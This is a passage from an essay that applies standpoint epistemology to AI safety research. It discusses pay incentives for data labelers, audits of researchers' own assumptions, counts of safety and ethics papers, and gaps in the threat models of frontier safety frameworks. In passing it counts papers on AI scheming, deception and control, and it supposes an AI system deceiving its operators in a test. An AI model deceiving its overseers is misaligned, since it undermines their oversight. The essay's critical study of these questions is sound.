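expected pay = chance that most others choose the same label × 10 cents

If she thinks there is a 70% chance that most others will mark the answer safe, she can expect to earn an average of 7 cents for answering "safe" and only 3 cents for "harmful". A rejection also lowers her approval rate and her chance of getting other work.

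An approval threshold does not prevent this, because harmful answers may be rare. If 97% of the answers in a batch are safe, a worker who waits five seconds and marks every answer safe will be right 97% of the time. That is above a 95% threshold, even though the worker has missed every harmful answer.

Ruth's Tuesday raises the question of how pay, time limits and rejection rules alter the labels from which models learn. A narrower question that can be tested is whether labelers who lose pay when they disagree with the majority miss more harmful answers than labelers who don't. The answer could be no, since most labelers may pay no attention to what others will say, or the platform may catch the problem in some other way. Asking "Why are labelers careless?" would be worse because it means looking for the fault in the workers, and asking "How badly do rejection rules damage safety?" means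 assuming the damage.

Ruth could not answer the narrower question herself, just as the woman with the shared passwords could not answer hers. She doesn't know how the platform combines her labels with other people's or what the developer does with them afterwards.

Others have studied how pay affects labels, but from the company's side. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each label depends on the item and on a number that represents both the annotator's commitment and the quality of the labels. The payment scheme should lead annotators to choose a value that suits the company. The company can check on workers with golden questions, which are tasks whose correct answers it already knows. Ruth reads carefully and knows the right answer but gives the wrong one, so her commitment doesn't match the quality of her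 labels. Golden questions would expose this only if the company had the right answer to some questions in Sheng.

So starting from Ruth's day adds the possibility that a quality check might lower quality, which is easy to overlook from the company's side. The topic itself is not wholly new.

### Testing the question

Researchers could test this with an ordinary experiment. They could take a few thousand chatbot answers and have a panel establish which are harmful. The panel would be paid by the hour, know the languages and slang involved, and discuss its disagreements. New labelers would then judge the same answers under randomly assigned conditions. Some would be paid by the hour, while others would be paid per task and have their labels rejected when they differed from the majority. The researchers would compare the share of harmful answers that each group missed. If hourly workers missed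 20% of 200 harmful answers and the others missed 30%, the gap would be a little over twice its standard error, which would justify a larger trial. The researchers could also train two copies of a small model, one on each set of labels, to see whether the difference affects the models' answers.

A third condition could use the payment scheme from *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a benchmark that compares news articles in four languages. Its annotators earned 26 cents for an accepted task in the main project. If the majority disagreed with them, they still earned 15 cents if they had left a valid comment, and they could appeal. They rated the project 4.98 out of 5. With those rates and the same 70% chance of disagreement, Ruth would expect 18.3 cents for marking the answer harmful and explaining why. She would expect 18.2 cents for marking it safe, assuming that she gets nothing if the majority disagrees.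 Honesty would no longer reduce her expected pay per task, though writing the comment would take time.

The most likely way to spoil the experiment is to let a majority of ordinary labelers decide which answers are harmful. Labelers who conform would then look accurate, and the team would find that the rejection rule works very well. If a sound test finds no difference, the team should give up the idea that the rule harms the labels. Ruth's complaint would still be valid, because she would still have lost her pay.

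The strict rules described above come from projects on durations and videos. They show that researchers use such rules, but neither they nor the accounts of data workers' conditions show whether such rules distort safety labels, which still needs to be tested.

### Researchers who don't belong to the group

Most people who could run this study have never labeled data for ten cents a task, but Harding did not think this ruled them out. Her examples of people who started from lives unlike their own include Hegel, Marx, and women who had never been prostitutes or suffered rape but argued from the experiences of women who had.

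Tilton defends the same conclusion against what she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which holds that people in dominant positions face inescapable limits on what they can know about oppression they do not suffer. The thesis follows from the claims that only marginalized people can achieve the corresponding standpoint and that anyone without it will remain ignorant of important things. Tilton rejects the first claim.

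Her main example concerns two white American feminists, Susan Brownmiller and Gerda Lerner. Brownmiller's influential 1975 book on rape drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Lerner had already criticized that myth in 1972 and noted that Black women saw through it early. Brownmiller's social position may help explain her mistake, but it did not make it inevitable.

Tilton still thinks that marginalized people have a head start. Other philosophers cite their better evidence and stronger incentives, and Tilton adds that they notice friction between their own experience and the stereotypes about them. Ruth has all three advantages. She sees which labels the platform rejects, she knows she isn't careless, and each rejection costs her money. A researcher can get some of the evidence by going through rejected tasks with her, but needs some other incentive.

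Researchers can also listen too submissively. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, by Tilton and Toole, argues that standpoint theory calls for including marginalized people, not for deferring to them by accepting their judgment as one's own. Tilton and Toole think habitual deference keeps people in dominant positions from learning to look for evidence and ask critical questions themselves. A team that included Ruth would have her help design a test that might disprove her claim that rejection rules spoil the labels, instead of deferring to her and reporting the claim as fact.

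The opposite danger is that outsiders become overconfident. Tilton borrows the philosopher Mariana Ortega's idea of "loving, knowing ignorance", which describes white feminists who read and cite women of color, mean well, and still misunderstand them. Tilton responds that people can achieve a standpoint to a greater or lesser degree, and that talking with members of a group lets outsiders check their ideas in a way that reading does not. She leaves open how to judge who has done enough.

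Her argument establishes that outsiders can succeed, but Lerner is only one example and doesn't show how often they do. A research group can at least show its draft question to the people it came from, ask which parts are redundant or miss the point, and bring some of them onto the team. For example, Krystal Kauffman, a data worker and organizer, is one of Miceli's coauthors.

### What happens to knowledge that people share

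Even a team that understands Ruth perfectly could harm her. In *Bury Your Friends in the Morning, Protest in the Afternoon*, the philosopher Carol Hay (2025) warns that mainstream institutions may treat what marginalized people know as a resource to extract. She is responding to a book by Jordan Pascoe and Mitch Stripling that recommends using such knowledge to improve disaster response. Hay objects to asking what "they" can teach "us", because the question leaves "us" with the authority to decide which knowledge counts and what to do with it.

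Her title comes from a slogan of the AIDS crisis that ends with "dance all night". She argues that queer parties were both a pleasure and a form of resistance, and that they depended on being among other queer people. In her experience, both the party and the resistance suffered when straight crowds took over these spaces. She concludes that some knowledge works only in opposition and stops working once everyone has it. She wants marginalized people to be able to ask what they will get out of sharing their knowledge, and to refuse.

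This warning applies to data work. Suppose Ruth and her colleagues protect their income by using a group chat to share which tasks seem to be golden questions and which kinds of answers the platform tends to reject. A researcher who publishes this as a finding about label quality gives the platform a reason to change the golden questions, watch the workers more closely and close some accounts. The safety team gets better data, but the workers who supplied the knowledge are worse off.

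Hay's evidence is mostly her own experience of queer life, and her conclusion doesn't apply to everything data workers know. Many of them want publicity. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, workers helped document their conditions for union advocacy, so the research served their own purposes. Hay's warning applies best to tactics that protect workers only while their employer doesn't know about them.

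Before the third step, a team can therefore agree with the workers on who will benefit, what the workers may withhold, and whether they can stop a detail from being published. A team that keeps this agreement may have to leave out its best evidence. In Ruth's case the loss would be small, because an experiment on rejection rules can go ahead without any mention of the group chat.

### Simulated participants

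A team short of time might ask a language model to play Ruth. Researchers already use models as annotators. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* collected labels from six models as well as from people, and excluded two of the models because their agreement scores were too low. Researchers can make this kind of check when several annotators answer the same question, but they can't check a model's account of someone's day this way unless they also interview the person.

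A simulated worker would probably lack the three advantages that Tilton describes. The model playing Ruth has never had a label rejected, has no income to lose, and has no experience of its own that could clash with a stereotype. If the texts it learned from contain an outsider's picture of African data workers as helpless victims, it may well repeat that picture, whereas Ruth would notice that it doesn't fit her. The texts are also likely to include too little from workers themselves, since Miceli and colleagues observe that workers' voices are largely absent from the research about them.

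Running the simulation many times would not solve this. A hundred simulated workers from one model share its training data, so their agreement is no more informative than the agreement among the teams in the earlier example who all counted complaints. They may also differ less than real workers do, and Harding's method depends on lives that conflict. Developers may also have trained the model on labels collected under the rules the study is supposed to examine.

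These are reasons to expect simulation to be a poor substitute, and a team can test whether it is. Before its interviews, the team could have a model write accounts of a data worker's day. After the interviews, it could count how many of the facts that surprised it in the real accounts had already appeared in the simulated ones. If most of them had, it would make sense to use simulation more. In the meantime, models can help draft guide questions for real people to correct. A simulated worker asked what its colleagues earn would probably give a plausible figure, whereas the worker in the Data Workers' Inquiry told the researchers that there was no point in asking.

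## Making the researchers part of what is studied

The safety team drew its question about a labeling platform from Ruth's working day. Strong reflexivity requires the team to also ask what shaped its own work. Harding listed the stages at which shared beliefs "function as evidence": choosing problems, forming hypotheses, designing the research, collecting data, interpreting them, deciding when to stop and reporting the results.

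Harding's account suggests a three-part procedure for examining these stages, although she did not write one herself. At each stage, researchers write down their assumptions. They then look for what sustains each assumption, such as funding, careers, discussion forums or publication norms. Finally, they ask people outside their community to criticize the list, because an assumption that everyone on the team shares will probably be missing from it.

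### An audit of one experiment

The team planning the experiment on rejection rules might begin with a list like this:

| Stage | What the team takes for granted | What may keep the belief in place |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Bad labels matter because they make the model less safe | The budget is for model safety, not for labelers' pay |
| Hypotheses | Labelers respond mainly to money | Published models of labeling describe workers this way |
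| Design | New recruits will behave like experienced workers | New recruits are cheap and easy to find |
| Data | A paid panel can settle which answers are harmful | The analysis needs one correct label per answer |
| Interpretation | Missing a harmful answer is worse than flagging a harmless one | Harmful answers reach the news, and needless refusals rarely do |
| Stopping | One trial without a difference is enough to drop the idea | The conference deadline and the end of the budget |
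| Reporting | The readers who matter are other researchers | Careers depend on conference papers |

Some of these beliefs may well be true, but writing them down lets people dispute them. Ruth could object to the one about new recruits. New recruits have no approval rate to protect and don't yet depend on the account for their rent, so they may label honestly where Ruth would not. The experiment could then find no difference, and the team would drop a correct hypothesis. To avoid this, the team could also recruit some experienced labelers and pay them afterwards for every label the experiment rejected.

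People who write to the chatbot in Sheng might object to the assumption about interpretation. If labelers flag anything doubtful, a model trained on their labels may refuse ordinary questions in Sheng, so the team would have to count needless refusals as well as missed harms.

*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist that overlaps with part of the audit. The paper criticizes AI researchers for equating rigor with the correct use of methods, and it adds five other kinds of rigor. Epistemic rigor, for instance, concerns the background knowledge behind a choice of problem, and normative rigor concerns the norms and values that influence the work. One example in the paper is research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Careful statistics can't fix such research, because it assumes that people's looks reveal their character. A team could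 use the checklist for the first part of the audit, but it would still have to trace the causes of its beliefs and find outside critics.

Safety researchers also have an argument for including outsiders. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Jacqueline Harding, not Sandra, 2024) describes a 2023 Stanford workshop where the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted a proof from earlier work with Simon Zhuang. The proof concerns a system that optimizes only some of the things a person cares about. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever it isn't measuring. Hadfield-Menell replaced the one person with several people who each care about something different. Anyone whose concern the system leaves out then ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits.

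Audience members doubted that the proof fits real systems, because the result may not hold if the things people care about depend on one another. The proof also describes an optimizing system, and a research field doesn't optimize a single formula, so the argument is only an analogy when applied to choosing research questions.

### What keeps a field's beliefs in place

Researchers have done some of the tracing for AI safety as a whole. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of risks to humanity's existence.

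They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who wants to build technology ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, discusses them on online forums and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. At a company that builds language models, the same person spends free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Each step is reasonable, but the books, discussions and research all come from one community.

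Ahmed and colleagues identify four practices that hold the community together, which Ahmed described in more detail at the Stanford workshop. The first is online community-building, which includes career advice from organizations such as 80,000 Hours. It also includes the AI Alignment Forum, which substitutes for a journal and whose moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute. The second is forecasting, which motivates research and draws in new people, especially when AI advances faster than predicted. The third is producing research, much of it at AI companies or at nonprofits that effective altruists fund. The fourth is holding prize competitions, which Ahmed considered less important.

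Ahmed and colleagues also report that in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and that its grants strengthened the community and its influence. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

For an audit, the study provides a list of places where people could pass on a shared assumption without meeting anyone who rejects it. None of this shows that the community's beliefs are wrong. Physicists also train one another and award prizes, and Ahmed suggested that AI ethics researchers could learn from the safety community's organizing. Workshop participants added that neither community is uniform, and that many safety researchers had turned from distant catastrophes to risks in the next five to ten years.

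In a 2021 paper, Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. They focused on what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the field's original and by far most influential one. They argued that it builds moral values into its analysis of risk. For example, its key texts describe stopping a technology as very difficult, undesirable or impossible, and recommend slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp asked why controlling the pace of technologies in this way should be easier than a ban.

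Cremer reports in a post about the paper *Democratising Risk* that it went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be skeptical. Some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Other people thanked the two authors privately but would not have dared to write the paper themselves. Cremer also thought reviewers demanded much stronger proof from this paper than from papers closer to orthodox views.

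Several funders replied below the post. One wrote that he would not hold such criticism against anyone in his decisions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work. The head of EA Funds offered to pay for critiques. These replies are good evidence of the funders' intentions, but people who fear losing funding may stay silent even if their fear is mistaken.

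Another, less troubling explanation for the reviewers' resistance is that they found the paper's arguments weak. One commenter thought it asserted many of its points without arguing for them and ignored standard replies. Cremer's account gives only one side, so it can't show whether the reviewers were biased against critics or disliked weak arguments. An experiment could test this by giving each reviewer one of two short papers with the same structure and equally strong evidence, one supporting the field's usual conclusion and the other opposing it. If reviewers demanded more proof from the opposing paper, that would support Cremer's suspicion.

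### Who works with whom

An assumption is also more likely to survive if the people who reject it work elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each paper by the share of its keywords that came from safety, and each author by their papers.

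Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but 51% of the same authors had used keywords from both fields, so the division also exists within many researchers' own work.

They also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest coauthor chains linking the two fields. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the link between the fields looks fragile mostly because a few prolific people connect everybody in the network. Within five steps from coauthor to coauthor, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is better evidence of a divide.

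People can read and criticize work by researchers they have never written with, so coauthorship doesn't measure how widely criticism spreads. It also doesn't explain why some researchers don't write together. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but researchers who simply work on different problems would produce a similar coauthorship network.

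Critics of AI safety argue that its focus on existential risk diverts money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening. Critics of AI ethics argue that its recommendations are too hard to turn into engineering. Both arguments belong on an audit's list of assumptions because each gives one community a reason not to read the other's work.

### What the papers study

In *Whose Safety?*, the most detailed count so far, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined the content of the papers. They started from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all human beings. They reasoned that if AI safety does the same, research on racial harm will stay out of the venues where safety researchers publish, safety papers will rely on measurements of models, and researchers will describe racial harm as bias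 rather than as a safety problem. They stated beforehand what results would count against each prediction.

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing, and three cover ethics. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second model checked the safety and ethics candidates in more detail and confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

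Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew along with the conferences, staying between 5% and 7% of accepted papers, and safety overtook them in 2025. This is some evidence that safety has not displaced ethics in published papers, but the counts don't measure money or public attention.

The two groups of papers use very different evidence. A paper can appear in several rows:

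| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyze the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| attack a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

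Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (trying to explain what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with the dangers that the field stresses in public. Fourteen are on scheming and deception, eleven on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that may work against their operators, and one on biological risk.

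Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focus on race, but only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others are about safety measures. For instance, researchers found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Silva and Oduro conclude that all three of their expectations held.

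### How much the counts can support

The result depends heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition centered on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose it because AI developers use it in their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes "race research is classified as ethics" partly true by construction.

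To avoid this problem, they offer three measures they consider independent of the classification. One is how often safety papers mention race, but this isn't fully independent, because the rules already classify most papers on racial bias as ethics. The vocabulary of the 254 papers on race is a better measure, and so is where they were published. The three ethics conferences published 55% of those papers, but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

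A wider definition of AI safety would change this result. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this view conflicts with how people in the field talk. Under the simple view, most of the ethics papers would be safety papers, and 55% of the abstracts in the two groups combined mention harm to people. The gap between 11.3% and 77.8% is therefore a difference between two communities, and it doesn't show that research on preventing AI harms as a whole ignores people.

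The figure of 11.3% also depends on a coding rule that doesn't count mentions of "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as mentions of harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore count as not mentioning harm, although extinction would harm everyone. The figure measures how often safety researchers name a harm to people or groups in society, which is what an audit inspired by Harding needs to measure, but it doesn't measure how much they care about people.

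The absence of Black communities also has more than one possible explanation. Silva and Oduro recorded the names of communities only in papers that focus on race, so their results don't show how often safety abstracts name women, children, Americans or any other group. If the abstracts almost never name any group, the field is neglecting people in general, and the reason may be its engineering habits. If they name other groups but not Black people, the case for Wynter's explanation is much stronger. Someone could check by recoding the same abstracts.

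Machine coding adds some error. Silva and Oduro had a different model recode samples of the papers. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because most papers passed. Their improvement over chance was a little under half of the maximum possible. Agreement was much better on whether an abstract mentions harm and better still on whether it names Black communities. One author then judged the disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared would have been missed.

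The most serious limit concerns the 28 papers on catastrophic dangers. The study leaves out journals, workshops, preprints, company reports and forums, where Ahmed's work suggests much safety research appears. OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities, for example, are in its system card and not in conference proceedings. So the 1.3% may be badly wrong for the field, even if it is accurate for these conferences. It is still useful in an audit because it gives auditors a reason to ask whether outside reviewers ever examine the field's most alarming claims.

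The finding on participants is more reliable. Abstracts may omit a small user study, but a great many would have to do so to close a gap of nine to one. The gap hardly matters for some questions, such as how a model adds numbers, which researchers can answer without interviewing users. But a team that measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and never asks people what happened after they used it, assumes that its test captures the harm. That assumption belongs in the audit under data collection, and interviews with a few dozen users could show whether it is true.

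### Positionality statements and self-study

Many researchers already practice something that looks like reflexivity when they write positionality statements, which describe the background and experiences that may have influenced them. Olteanu and colleagues recommend such statements and include their own. In it, they list their disciplines, from computer systems to philosophy, and say they worry about "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings". A reader can then check whether they judge speculative safety research more harshly than other work with the same flaws.

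A statement like this begins the first part of an audit, but its authors can report only the influences they have noticed. It usually leaves out who funds the research and what would happen to the authors' careers if they reached another conclusion, and nobody from outside corrects it. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) cites analyses of reflective practices in AI research which suggest that authors engage too little with how their position influences their results, or with their responsibility for harm. Those analyses cover more than positionality statements, and they don't test whether a better statement would improve the research.

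Publication rules can also be an obstacle. Silva and Oduro withheld their statement to keep the paper anonymous and planned to add it to the final version. If the statement helps readers notice bias, reviewers of the anonymous version don't get that help.

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa went much further by studying their own experience. They are graduate students who felt like outsiders in AI research, and they used collaborative autoethnography, in which a group analyzes its members' lives for evidence about the institutions around them. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion. Each of them then looked for themes in the notes separately. After comparing their results, they wrote three accounts that covered the main themes.

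In one account, students in an introductory data science course had to predict insurance risk from medical records and, as a routine step, delete patients whose data were unusual. The account's three authors realized that they belonged to the groups being deleted. A discussion question asked about the people behind the missing records, but the next step used the reduced data anyway. The students could not argue with an automatic grader, had little time, and trusted their professors to have thought about the deletions.

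This is close to what the second part of an audit needs. It identifies the assumption that unusual patients are noise and traces how a grading program, deadlines and a student's reluctance to doubt an expert sustain it. It also describes "affect abstraction", in which researchers distance themselves emotionally from their work to tolerate the harm they see. On this account, the discomfort that students learn to ignore is a sign that the method has left something out.

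But the same three people supplied the experiences, coded them and interpreted them, so their agreement is weak evidence that other students reacted as they did. Their paper also concerns AI research in general, not safety research. It is most useful as a source of questions for ordinary tests. A course could have students train the insurance model with and without the unusual patients, then compare its errors on those patients. Deleting them might make no difference, or it might improve the average while making predictions much worse for the unusual patients.

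### The origin of a belief and its truth

Gebru and Torres trace the field's assumptions further back than student groups and grading programs. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a prominent member of the Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres hold that racist, classist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. They urge researchers to instead build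 systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

An obvious objection is that this commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed correlation and regression, but it would be foolish to reject regression for that reason. Similarly, if an AI system deceives its operators in a test, the result is just as worrying if the tester admires Huxley.

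The objection shows only that the ancestry of AI safety doesn't prove its warnings false. It doesn't refute the historical claim, which has to be checked against documents, or the claim about present attitudes, which needs its own evidence and is easy to overstate. According to notes on the paper from Globaia, a website that has mapped the seven ideologies, not everyone associated with them holds all the views, and many people working on AI don't know of the connection. Also, the paper mainly criticizes the drive to build general AI. Silva and Oduro extend its argument to the safety movement, some of whose members want to slow that drive down.

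Sandra Harding thought that true beliefs have social causes too, so she would not treat the causes of a belief as a refutation. But they can affect how much weight to give to the fact that many people hold it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain risk is serious, and then learns that most researchers in a field believe it is. If there is a 90% chance that most of them would believe this when the risk is serious, and a 20% chance when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 53%. But if the field mainly recruits people who are already worried, the second chance might be 80% instead of 20%, and the estimate should rise only to about 22%.

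These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a study like that of Ahmed and colleagues can matter without refuting anything. If recruitment works as they describe, outsiders should give less weight to the field's consensus and look more closely at its arguments and experiments, because recruitment doesn't change how strong those are.

An audit therefore produces hypotheses, which researchers have to test in the usual way. Silva and Oduro report that the ideologies rely on the eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single scale will expect an AI system's abilities to rise together, and researchers can check this against test scores. They can also test the charge that companies use safety language to avoid accountability, by comparing what companies promise with what they disclose after someone has been harmed. If the predictions fail,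 the history may still be true, but it would no longer be a reason to change the research.

### Auditing the critics

The people who write these critiques have funders, conferences and careers too. Harding applied her standard to her own side, writing that some feminisms produce distorted accounts of race, class and sexuality, and that we need the notion of objectivity to tell which ones do. Gebru and Torres should therefore be asked the same questions as the researchers they criticize, such as what would happen to a member of their community who concluded that the risk of losing control of AI was more urgent than bias.

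Silva and Oduro concede that AI ethics has faults, citing work that criticizes it for treating ethical problems as puzzles with universal answers and for misunderstanding how technology works in people's lives. Their own data suggest similar problems. More than two thirds of ethics papers use automated metrics, and fewer than one in ten use data from participants. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without naming a specific group. Only 1.8% of ethics papers name Black communities.

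This could go on forever, since whoever audits the critics has assumptions too. A research group can stop when another round of outside criticism no longer changes a question, a measurement or a prediction. It should choose the outsiders carefully, because ethics and safety researchers criticizing each other would still miss whatever both overlook. Both may overlook the work that Ruth does. Silva and Oduro's categories for safety research don't include labor, and only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers are mainly about labor and data work.

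## Threat modeling

Safety teams write many of their assumptions into threat models, so they are a good place to see what would change if the questions came from marginalized lives. The security engineer Adam Shostack organizes threat modeling around four questions. What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? A team at an online bank might answer the first with a diagram of how passwords and payments move between customers' phones and the bank's servers. It would then look for places where a thief could break in, choose defenses and test them.

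The first answer limits the others. A team that diagrams phones and servers will think of attacks on them, but will probably miss a son who manages his elderly mother's account and steals her savings.

### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers set out threat models for their most capable systems in frontier safety frameworks. These specify dangerous capabilities, how each could cause harm, a level of severity, and the required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, includes the capability to automate entire cyberattacks against reasonably well-protected targets. This could cause harm because attackers would no longer depend on scarce skilled labor and could launch many more attacks. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with this capability is at the "High" level,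 and OpenAI has to guard it against theft and misuse before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

This version dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching thresholds the company had mostly imagined in 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra was the first model to meet.

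OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is currently at version 3.1, which dates from April 2026.

| Framework | What counts as severe | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
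| OpenAI, Governance | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
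| Google DeepMind | Threats that call for the strictest governance | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |

These thresholds leave out most of the harm people now suffer through technology. OpenAI explains that its other safety work covers lesser harms, and that a high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, to keep its scaling policy focused. Google DeepMind (2025) also writes that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, which, according to the online summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, trigger an assessment before a risk becomes critical. This division of labor is reasonable as long as someone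 in each company builds equally careful threat models for the harms below the threshold.

### What the thresholds leave out

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The man in the opening example could use an AI assistant to watch the woman he lives with. This risk is plausible, and a team could measure how readily the assistant helps him. It fails the severity criterion because he harms one person. It may also fail the last criterion, because the harm builds up over months and she may still be able to stop it.

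It is less clear whether the risk is net new. He could already read her messages in 2021, OpenAI's example of a baseline year. But under OpenAI's definition, an outcome also counts as new if nobody could previously achieve it at the same scale or cost. Reading everything another person writes used to take hours a day, whereas an assistant could do it continuously and report only what he wants to know.

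Severity depends on how a developer adds up harm. *Safer (Cyber)Spaces* (Słupska, 2022) cites a United Nations study which found that partners or relatives had killed 58% of female homicide victims worldwide. These killings usually happen one at a time. Suppose ten million households use the same AI agent, and each year it contributes to a grave injury in one household out of 10,000. That makes 1,000 grave injuries a year. If OpenAI added them up, the total would reach "thousands" within a few years, though no single incident would come close to 50 deaths.

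The list of risks also depends on whom a document has to satisfy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria and because many of the problems seemed to need societal solutions. Yet OpenAI's Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, although the company calls its approach to this risk exploratory. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so a man who manipulates one woman is still outside the list. Such omissions can spread because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

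Silva and Oduro report that most frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination, but they name two exceptions, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the language model developer Cohere. Both companies are among the twelve developers whose policies METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. By their account, then, a framework can cover harms that no attacker intends and that kill nobody. But neither category covers the controlling partner's use, which is malicious and isn't discrimination at scale.

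OpenAI decides which risks to cover using its own research and feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. The people exposed to a risk can report incidents later through support tickets and forms, but a woman whose partner reads her email may not dare to. The complaint counts in the phone app example have the same problem.

### The abusive partner in computer security

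Computer security had a similar dispute before AI agents existed. Słupska begins with the evil maid attack, a well-known threat model in which a businessman leaves his laptop in a hotel room and a maid uses a USB drive to install a fake password prompt. He types in his password, and she comes back the next day to steal his data. Given how much harassment hotel workers face, Słupska asks how often maids have threatened businessmen's security and how often businessmen have threatened theirs. Researchers have written very little about protecting the maid, though a good deal about protecting the businessman.

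The "maid" stands for anyone who can touch the laptop, so the same defenses protect a woman whose partner tampers with hers, unless he already knows the password. But Słupska argues that the choice of characters affects which cases researchers think of. An abusive partner is much more likely than a maid to have repeated access to someone's devices, yet security research had historically ignored him. Some in the field would say that their job is to defend devices, not to settle political questions, but Słupska replies that devices always belong to somebody.

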